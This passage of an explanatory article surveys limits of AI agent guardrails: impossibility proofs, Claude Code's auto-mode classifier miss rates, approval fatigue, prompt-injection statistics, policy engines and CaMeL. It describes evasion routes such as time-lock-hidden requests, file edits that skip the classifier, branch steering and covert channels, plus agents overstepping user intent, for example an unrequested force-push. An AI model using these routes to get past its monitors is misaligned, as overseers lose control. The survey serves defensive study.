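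Programs like these do not usually arise by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2%, a 16-step test passed 2.9%, and a 32-step test passed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more passed no unsafe programs of any length. These figures exclude programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not determine.

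Longer confidentiality tests still made one error, which was to fail some compliant programs. Tests of 64 steps or more failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of them, depending on program length. The programs that failed the longest tests published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so their outputs never matched when the test stopped.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". The simulation supports this for random strings of instructions, but agents do not write programs at random, and the paper does not estimate error rates for deployed agents. An attacker can easily defeat a fixed test. One of the paper's programs counts down from a chosen number *d* and performs the forbidden action at step 2*d* + 3. If *d* is 63, the action comes at step 129, just after a 128-step test ends.

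### Lists that admit enough

A gatekeeper can still be useful without judging every program correctly. Let *P* be the set of all permitted programs, *O* the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and *A* the programs it actually admits. The gatekeeper meets all its obligations and admits nothing forbidden if

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

meaning that *A* contains everything in *O* and nothing outside *P*. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can achieve this exactly when some set between *O* and *P* has a membership test that always finishes.

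For example, a firm's staff might need only scripts that follow one of twenty templates, none of which can delete a file. A gatekeeper can compare each script with the templates and refuse anything else. It will refuse many safe scripts, but nobody at the firm needs them. Linux takes a similar approach with small programs that extend its kernel, the core of the operating system. It accepts only those it can prove safe. This solution stops working if the firm insists on running every safe script that anyone might write, because *O* is then as large as *P*.

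Simple lists of permitted programs can exclude many safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested such lists on small finite models of programs, where exact classification is possible. A list that admitted only models without the forbidden action never admitted an unsafe one. But it admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and only 47.3% of those with five.

### Vassilev's proof about prompts

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, makes a more sweeping claim in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025; published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026). Vassilev uses a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it. Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every mathematical truth. The trade publication Help Net Security reported Vassilev's claim in *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the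 right prompt* without questioning the proof.

The proof uses a text's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the text. A million repetitions of the letter "a" have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random letters have high complexity because the shortest program that prints them is probably about as long as the text.

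Vassilev takes the set of prompts that a policy blocks and argues that it is infinite, since anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless words. For some number *n*, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is one of these prompts. The argument then goes as follows:

1. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
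2. Suppose that a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some prompt. A search program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first proof that the checker accepts, and output the prompt.
3. The search program is short. Only the number *n* in it changes, and writing *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the total is about 10,020 bits.
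4. The search program therefore outputs the prompt with far fewer than *n* bits, although the accepted proof established that no program could. So a reliable checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, once *n* is large enough.

This argument is sound, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published its general form in 1974. But Vassilev then concludes that some prompts will evade the policy, which does not follow. The truth that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs. To block a request for bomb-making instructions, a filter has to recognise what the request is for, but it does not need to know the length of the shortest program that would print the request. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that the policy blocks, so the proof does not identify any prompt that gets through.

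Vassilev's proof does not establish that a filter must let some harmful prompt through. That would require an assumption about which prompts the filter has to accept, and the proof has none. A filter with a single rule, to refuse everything, blocks every harmful prompt, and the theorem about program lengths still holds for the prompts it blocks. That filter is useless, but a parcel firm could offer a less extreme one, an assistant that accepts ten fixed questions and refuses any other text.

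Vassilev also offers a version of the argument for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table could in principle list the right verdict for each one. Nobody could build that table, because 26 letters and a space are enough to make more than 10¹⁴³ different texts of 100 characters. Vassilev is right that no organisation could test every prompt, but this follows from limited resources and not from Gödel's theorems.

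The finite proof also has a flaw. In one of its two cases, short programs output all the blocked prompts, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker does not verify the statement. But the theorem is about a true statement that the checker cannot verify, and a good checker should not verify a false one.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work and has a similar gap. Hasan proves that a fixed verifier cannot prove the combined statement "this behaviour complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than *n*" once *n* is large enough. Hasan concludes from this that the verifier cannot certify all compliant behaviour. But the complexity claim alone makes the combined statement unprovable. If the policy is that a car must not exceed 50 kilometres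 an hour, a verifier can read the speed and compare it with the limit, however complex the rest of the record is.

### What remains of Vassilev's case

Vassilev has better reasons for pessimism than the theorem. In NIST's June 2026 announcement, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, Vassilev stresses that human language offers limitless ways to hide harmful intent. The paper's examples include presenting a request as fiction, escalating gradually over a conversation, and drawing a forbidden word with keyboard symbols. A question about how people break banks' encryption might come from a historian, a student or a thief. A filter that has to let people write freely will probably misjudge some such prompts, and tests of real filters find many misses.

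Pérez-Acle's argument can also repair part of the claim. If a prompt can contain a program that the model will run, then whether the prompt is harmful may depend on whether some computation ever finishes, so no filter can judge all such prompts correctly. A filter could still avoid missing harmful ones by refusing every prompt that contains a program, but it would also refuse legitimate requests from programmers.

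The claim is least convincing for controls that do not judge language, such as access rules and network protections. Vassilev counts these as guardrails and told NIST that some prompt can always potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system. But no prompt can make the office assistant reveal a password that never enters its environment.

Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the proof, and it is sensible for any filter that has to interpret language. Vassilev recommends that red teams, groups who attack a system to test it, search constantly for new adversarial prompts, and that developers update their guardrails against each prompt the teams find. Firms should also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

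### Prompts that a weaker filter cannot read

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that hides a message so that nobody can read it without doing a set amount of computation. An attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as part of an ordinary prompt. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle and act on the request, but the filter does not, so it detects nothing unusual. Filters usually have less computing time than models because firms want them to be cheap and fast.

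The theorem implies that an efficient filter has to treat the harmful and harmless prompts alike, so it can block the harmful ones only by blocking the harmless ones too. A filter that refuses everything is therefore not a counterexample. Vassilev's proof does not include this requirement that a filter remain useful.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have plausible candidates but have not proved that any of them works. The result also shows only that some models have this weakness. A model that cannot open the puzzle will not act on the hidden request, and a filter with as much computing time as the model could open the puzzle too. A gate on an agent's actions doesn't have to read the prompt, so Ball and colleagues' broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe seems too strong for agents. If a hidden request leads the office assistant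 to ask for every customer in the region, the one-customer rule will still block the query.

### What a guardrail's maker can claim

None of these theorems prevents a maker from promising that a particular action will never happen. For example, the maker of the office assistant could promise that it will never run a query covering more than one customer. A gate can enforce that rule whatever prompts an attacker sends, as long as every query passes through the gate and nobody tampers with it. If a query for two customers gets through, the gate has an ordinary defect that the theorems do not make unavoidable.

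Cohen's and Pérez-Acle's proofs show that if programs can perform any computation, no code checker can block every malicious program without ever blocking a legitimate one. A checker could meet the first requirement alone by refusing every program, or the second alone by admitting every program. Its maker can also promise to admit only programs from a checkable list, if users accept the loss of some safe programs.

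For a rule that depends on the meaning of a text, such as a ban on sending personal information, the maker must rely on measured error rates. Ray shows that for any given information about a proposed action, there is a best possible trade-off between the miss rate and the false refusal rate. A better filter can get closer to this limit, but combining filters with the same information cannot get past it. That takes new information, such as a list of who can read a channel.

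Ray also examines a statistical method that uses a sample of known violations to set a filter's threshold and guarantee a maximum miss rate. The guarantee holds only if future violations resemble the sample, so it does not cover an attacker who rewords a request to look harmless. Because the method can meet its target by blocking everything, a maker who publishes a guaranteed miss rate should also publish the rate of false refusals.

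## Classifiers and human approval: how often they miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives both of these rates for Claude Code's auto mode. In this mode, a second language model acts as the classifier. It reads the riskier actions that the agent proposes and allows or blocks each one. Previously, Claude Code asked users for permission before it edited a file, ran a command or used the network, and they approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic found that people who approve requests all day stop reading them closely, which it calls approval fatigue. It built auto mode mainly for users who had turned the requests off altogether, but the mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

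### What the classifier reviews

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code takes each proposed action through a fixed order of steps and stops at the first one that applies:

1. The user's own rules allow the action, refuse it or require a question to the user. Someone might always allow the command that runs a project's tests. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any program run, such as one that allows every Python command.
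2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead without review. Edits to a list of protected files, including Claude Code's own settings, are an exception and go to the classifier.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The second step is meant to save time. Developers usually keep their projects under version control, which stores earlier versions of each file, so they can inspect an edit later and undo it.

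The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results, where planted instructions would usually appear. A separate filter scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

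If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a classifier that doesn't receive the results can't tell whether the agent looked that ID up or made it up. When Anthropic gave the classifier the missing text, it caught fewer overreaching actions. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

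Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish any code. The classifier enforces such a limit by rereading the conversation at every check. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that this may remove the message containing the limit. A written rule that refuses the action still applies after the conversation is shortened.

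When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached this limit, because there was no user to ask. It now blocks the action and lets the agent continue, so an agent working overnight can keep proposing actions no matter how many times it has been blocked. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

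### Nine misses among 52 actions

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured the effect on three sets of actions.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from staff use of Claude Code | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
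| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes nearly all the false refusals but roughly triples the misses. On 500 ordinary actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 42, and the full system about two. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points out that false refusals can also weaken security, because users who meet too many may disable the guardrail or grant broader permissions.

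The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of the miss rates but also the least precise, because the sample was small: the classifier missed nine of 52 actions. The true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier may do better or worse on those actions.

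In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier treated the request as permission, although the user had not mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

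This kind of error is hard to remove because the dangerous action and the permitted one can be identical. *Same Operation, Different Permission* tests this by keeping the operation fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. The office assistant's clerk would face this problem too, since the same post containing a customer's address is fine if the driver needs the address and a leak if the driver doesn't.

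Given the 17% figure, Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement for someone who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. That summer, Anthropic tested how many people review carefully.

### How people do at the same job

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

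They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

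The gap is probably too large for flaws in the design to explain all of it. But the testers had none of their own code at risk, and developers protecting their own files might read more closely. The experiment therefore shows how badly people can do at routine approval, but not how well an attentive expert would do. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the classifier may catch fewer than 89% of borderline cases like the force-push. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a developer who often writes about prompt injection, accepts that the classifier works better than constant requests for approval, but adds that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

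By August, users were approving 97% of real requests. This doesn't show how often they missed dangerous ones, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one request in 100 were dangerous. Other figures from Anthropic are better evidence of inattention. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

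Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. This may be because people pay attention to a question they rarely get and can understand. Plans may also simply contain more to disagree with, since a user can reject one for being clumsy as well as for being dangerous. Either way, the office firm would do better to ask its clerk about a few unusual posts than about every parcel update.

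Anthropic also compared the two methods in real use. It used a language model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

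### File edits that skip the classifier

All the miss rates so far count only actions that reached the classifier. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) also counted actions that never reached it. In April 2026 they gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer cluster or deleting stale files from storage. The requests ranged from precise to vague ("my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention"), and each test environment contained similar items that the user had no right to touch. A fixed rule determined which items each request covered.

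The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 93 (36.8%) were edits to files in the project folder, and the classifier never examined those edits.

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, allowed | Safe, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 actions that the classifier reviewed | 27 | 64 | 47 | 22 |
| 93 file edits that it did not review | 0 | 51 | 42 | 0 |

Many of the edits happened because the agent could not find the usual command. Instead of running a command to delete a stored file, it removed the file's entry from the list of stored files in the project folder. It was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the classifier, but edits made that way were not checked. Version control also protects such a list less well than it protects source code, because removing an entry from a live list can take effect before anyone reviews the change.

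Overall, Claude Code allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. The classifier reviewed 91 of the 142 and missed 64, or 70.3%. The other 51 were edits that it did not review. If it had reviewed those edits and caught the same share, it would have caught about 15 more, and the overall miss rate would still have been about 70%. Most of the failures were therefore mistakes about permission, the same weakness that Anthropic had found in its own sample.

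The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed, and a stricter threshold could have blocked even more. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks. This difference of four tasks in 128 could be chance, since each task was run only once.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%. They designed their requests to be ambiguous, while Anthropic's sample came from ordinary work. They also used a single model, simulated tools and invented environments, and another language model graded the actions (it agreed with a human on 44 of 50). Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the code it protects and added rules against, for example, commands that also affect other users' jobs on a shared cluster. These changes may have lowered the miss rate on reviewed actions, but ordinary edits in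 the project folder still skip the classifier.

### What repetition does to a small miss rate

A miss rate describes one attempt, and an attacker can usually make many. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

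1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each email has a 0.1% chance of working (*p*) and the attacker can send 100 (*k*), the chance that at least one works is 9.5%.

The formula also applies when there is no attacker. If an unattended agent proposed three different overreaching actions, each with an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one would get through 43% of the time. In practice the chances would not be independent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will tend to repeat the same kind of mistake.

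Published tests of prompt injection show how far real attempts are from being independent. The tests measure how often the agent's own model obeys a planted instruction, without auto mode's classifier. Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds roughly 0.1% of the time, and that an adaptive attacker succeeds 5 to 6% of the time within 100 attempts. For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan for one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical screen.

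| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The difference between the calculated and measured rates in the first row could be due to rounding alone. "Roughly 0.1%" could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, for which the formula gives 4.9% to 13.9%. The measured 5 to 6% falls within that range.

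The results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are too far from the prediction for that. Some scenarios are probably much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts at the hard ones keep failing. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 6.3% of scenarios. An adaptive attacker has the opposite effect, because learning from each failure makes later attempts more likely to succeed. A single-attempt rate doesn't show which effect is larger, so a maker who expects persistent attackers has to measure repeated attempts directly.

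The setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On the graphical screen, added safeguards lowered the attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Newer models do better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a *System Card* (2026) that describes the model's tests. According to The Decoder, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on another Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. They never succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode turned on.

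### None of 720 attempts

In the most impressive result for auto mode, Anthropic reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not been given in advance. A successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as fraud or stolen data.

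Trajectory Labs ran each of the 72 scenarios ten times per model, for a total of 720 runs per model. A competitor's result is consistent with this total: GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with its own automatic reviewer, had a success rate of 5.83%, or 42 out of 720.

The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^720, which falls below 5% once *p* is above about 0.4%, so 0.4% is a reasonable upper bound. But ten runs of one scenario are far from independent, because a model that recognises a trick the first time will probably recognise it the next nine times. If the ten runs count as one piece of evidence, the sample is 72, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 4%. The right figure is somewhere between the two, depending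 on how much the runs varied. Testing three models does not narrow this range much, since all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like those tested. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, not against the models under test or the classifier. In October 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and got past all twelve.

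The zero is also weak evidence about the classifier, because the classifier had almost nothing to stop. With all permission checks turned off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, this is two successes in 2,160 attempts. The Codex results are a better indication of what a reviewer can add. The automatic reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about two-thirds, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

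In a two-week joint exercise, the British AI safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, then tested the classifier again after Anthropic had strengthened it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. Among attacks Anthropic had never received, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses. It is still more useful than such an estimate to someone worried about attackers, because attackers will look for weaknesses too.

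### Requests that come from the user

A low miss rate gives no protection when the classifier never receives the fact that makes an action harmful. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, for example, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The classifier looks for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had entered the instructions. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

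The exercise took place before the release of auto mode, so the 24 runs do not measure its classifier. They do show why chance misses and structural misses need different remedies. The force-push was a chance miss. A better model, clearer instructions or a stricter threshold might have caught it, and a second run might have gone differently. The phishing prompt produced a structural miss. The only thing wrong with the request was that someone other than the employee had written it, and nothing in the conversation showed this, so better reading of the same conversation would not help. The unreviewed file edits are also structural misses, and Claude Code allowed all 51 of the unsafe ones.

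A rule that applies even when the user consents can close part of this gap. By August, Anthropic had added sending code or secrets to outside parties to the actions the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. Such a rule would stop the phishing prompt if the classifier recognised the upload as one of these actions. However, a user with a good reason to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, and an email that can persuade an employee to paste a prompt might persuade them to do that too.

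Willison describes an attack in which a software package's instructions tell developers to fetch model files with a certain command before running the tests. The command downloads a second package, which steals every file it can find. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. The default rules block downloading and running unknown code, but they allow the agent to install packages that the project itself lists, and a malicious project can list any package. The classifier would receive an ordinary installation command but not the code that steals the files.

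Anthropic concludes that the only reliable defences in the phishing case are in the environment. A network control blocks the upload no matter who requested it, and a file boundary keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach.

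## Permission rules and sandboxes: what they enforce and what gets through

Permission rules and sandboxes are deterministic, meaning the same action under the same rules always gets the same result. A network block, for example, compares an address with a list and does not estimate intent. These controls don't miss attacks at random, but an attack that stays within the rules gets past them every time.

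### A tool call in a policy engine

A policy engine is a program that compares each tool call with written rules before the harness runs it. Microsoft released an open-source one in April 2026 as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, 99% of checks take less than a tenth of a millisecond, negligible compared with the time a language model takes to reply.

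Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, describes the procedure. The engine receives the tool's name and inputs, and sometimes the agent's identity. Each rule tests one field of the request and has a priority and an action. The office firm might write these rules:

| Priority | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The tool is "delete customer" | Deny |
| 50 | The tool is "look up customer" or "post to chat" | Allow |
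| Default | No rule matches | Deny |

The engine checks the rules from highest to lowest priority and applies the first one that matches. A request to delete a customer matches the first rule, so the harness refuses it. A request to look up a customer matches only the second, so the harness allows it. A call to a tool that someone installed last week matches neither, so the default applies. If the engine hits an error, it refuses the call.

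Some engines can also ask a person for approval. Microsoft lists this as a third possible outcome. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which is in beta, checks the user's role and whether the tool reads, writes or deletes, and then allows the call, asks for approval or refuses.

The firm had to choose "deny" as its default because the engine in Microsoft's draft otherwise allows any call that no rule matches, including every call if no rules are loaded. The engine also treats a condition as unmatched if the request lacks the field that the condition tests, so a rule against posting in a certain channel does nothing if the harness omits the channel's name. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that a rule that refers to a tool by its usual name does not apply if the tool is registered under an unexpected one.

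Refusing by default solves missing rules and renamed tools, but it may not solve a missing channel name, because a lower-priority rule that allows posts would still match.

Large firms can put rules in separate folders, so that each team can add its own rules to the company's. The draft states that a team's rule can never override a company rule that denies something, whatever their priorities. But it lets a team set its file to inherit nothing, which removes every rule above it, including the denials. Anyone who can edit that file can apparently switch off the company's rules for that folder.

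A rule that an engine enforces is much more reliable than one that appears only in a model's instructions. When Microsoft relied on safety instructions alone, more than a quarter of 45 adversarial prompts led to a violation.

### Two permitted actions that leak a customer list

The engine's main gap is that it checks each call separately. In an example from Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, a policy allows an agent to read a database and to post messages on Slack, a team chat service. The agent can then read the customer list and post it in a public channel. The office firm's three rules have the same gap. In April 2026 Microsoft was planning rules that cover sequences of calls but had not released them.

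A monitor of the kind Schneider described could already ban all posts after a database lookup, but that would stop the office assistant from doing its job, which is to look up parcels and post about them.

The firm could instead have the engine search each post for forbidden text, which Microsoft's toolkit supports. A pattern for 16 digits in a row would catch many card numbers. It would miss a number that the assistant wrote out in words, or a list of names and addresses.

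Another remedy is to split the work between agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance written by specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outside in one agent. The office assistant has all three, because strangers email it and the delivery company reads one of its channels. But if the firm used two agents, they would still have to exchange information about parcels. The firm needs a way to allow some data into the channel and keep the rest out.

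### How CaMeL follows the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers and others introduced in 2025, attaches labels to data and checks them whenever the agent uses a tool. It builds on a proposal by Willison to divide an agent between two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design. Suppose a clerk asks the office assistant to tell the delivery company when a certain customer expects a parcel:

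1. The planning model reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails or records. It writes a short program that looks up the customer, extracts the delivery date and posts it in the delivery channel.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, looks up the customer. It stores the record with a label that gives its source and who may read it, and does not show the record to the planning model.
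3. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the record and returns the date. This model has no tools.
4. Before the interpreter posts the date, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

An attacker might hide an instruction in the record to post every customer's details. The planning model never reads it, so the program contains no such step. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but it can only return a wrong value, such as a card number instead of a date. If the label allows only staff to read the record, the policy will block the program from posting that value where outsiders can read it.

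The same policy would also block the real delivery date, because the date came from the same record. To fix this, the firm would have to store the date as a separate field that the delivery company may read. CaMeL can close the gap in Microsoft's example only if somebody decides who may read each piece of data and the program keeps the pieces separate.

Because the plan is written in advance, Nikolaou and colleagues can also check it before it runs. They can confirm, for example, that every path through a plan that opens a security ticket also closes it. A run-time monitor can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, and CaMeL's own policies can't express one because they look at one call at a time. The check is possible because CaMeL accepts only a restricted form of Python, without the unlimited loops that make programs in general impossible to check. The method treats each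 remaining loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted attacks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) cites the original result, in which the agent solved 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

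Later tests found much larger drops in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adaptation of CaMeL's released code, which completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks but blocked all 629 attacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on the banking tasks. These results come from different models and settings, so they don't give a single figure for how much CaMeL reduces task completion, but clearly not every firm should expect 77%.

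CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because it plans before seeing the data it will work with. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it without any policies on a benchmark of professional tasks. Its success rate across five models was on average 21.6 percentage points lower than an unprotected system's. For the two strongest models, the gap was 13.4 points. Better planners may therefore reduce this part of the loss, but they will not fix failures caused by overly strict policies.

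### Attacks that CaMeL leaves out

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is honest. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that a phishing message can make this assumption false, as happened in Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt. The paper also notes that CaMeL doesn't check the final text it shows the user. A summary of a malicious document could tell the user to forward a file, and the user might do it.

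False data is harder to stop than planted orders because it does not change the plan. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 attacks in which planted text imitated data from a trusted source. All the agents used GPT-5.2, which almost never obeyed ordinary planted instructions. The results for three of them were:

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
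|---|---|---|
| Only the model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Progent, which applies rules to each tool call | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded because a bug removed the labels from values that the quarantined model extracted from untrusted text. Strict mode also tracks indirect influence, such as a secret that determines which branch of the program runs. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did with no added defence. A firm might reasonably prefer Progent's 81.4% if it could tolerate an occasional successful attack.

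An attacker can also use false data to choose between branches that the plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. Such an agent's plan might include closing a cookie notice if one appears, so an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it. Policies help little here because the action is only a click at certain coordinates, and its meaning depends on what is on the screen. The adapted agents also kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones.

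Some leaks avoid the labels altogether, through modern versions of Lampson's covert channels. Tallam and Miller describe a program that fetches a web page as many times as a secret number specifies, so anyone who can read the page's access log learns the number. Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak, which arises because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If a program changes a public variable only for customers with low balances, the variable keeps its old value and public label for a rich customer, which reveals that the customer is rich. They also found that CaMeL restarts failed runs in a loop that it does not track. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so enough restarts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

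Splitting the work between agents creates one more gap, even if CaMeL protects each agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A second agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinator included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

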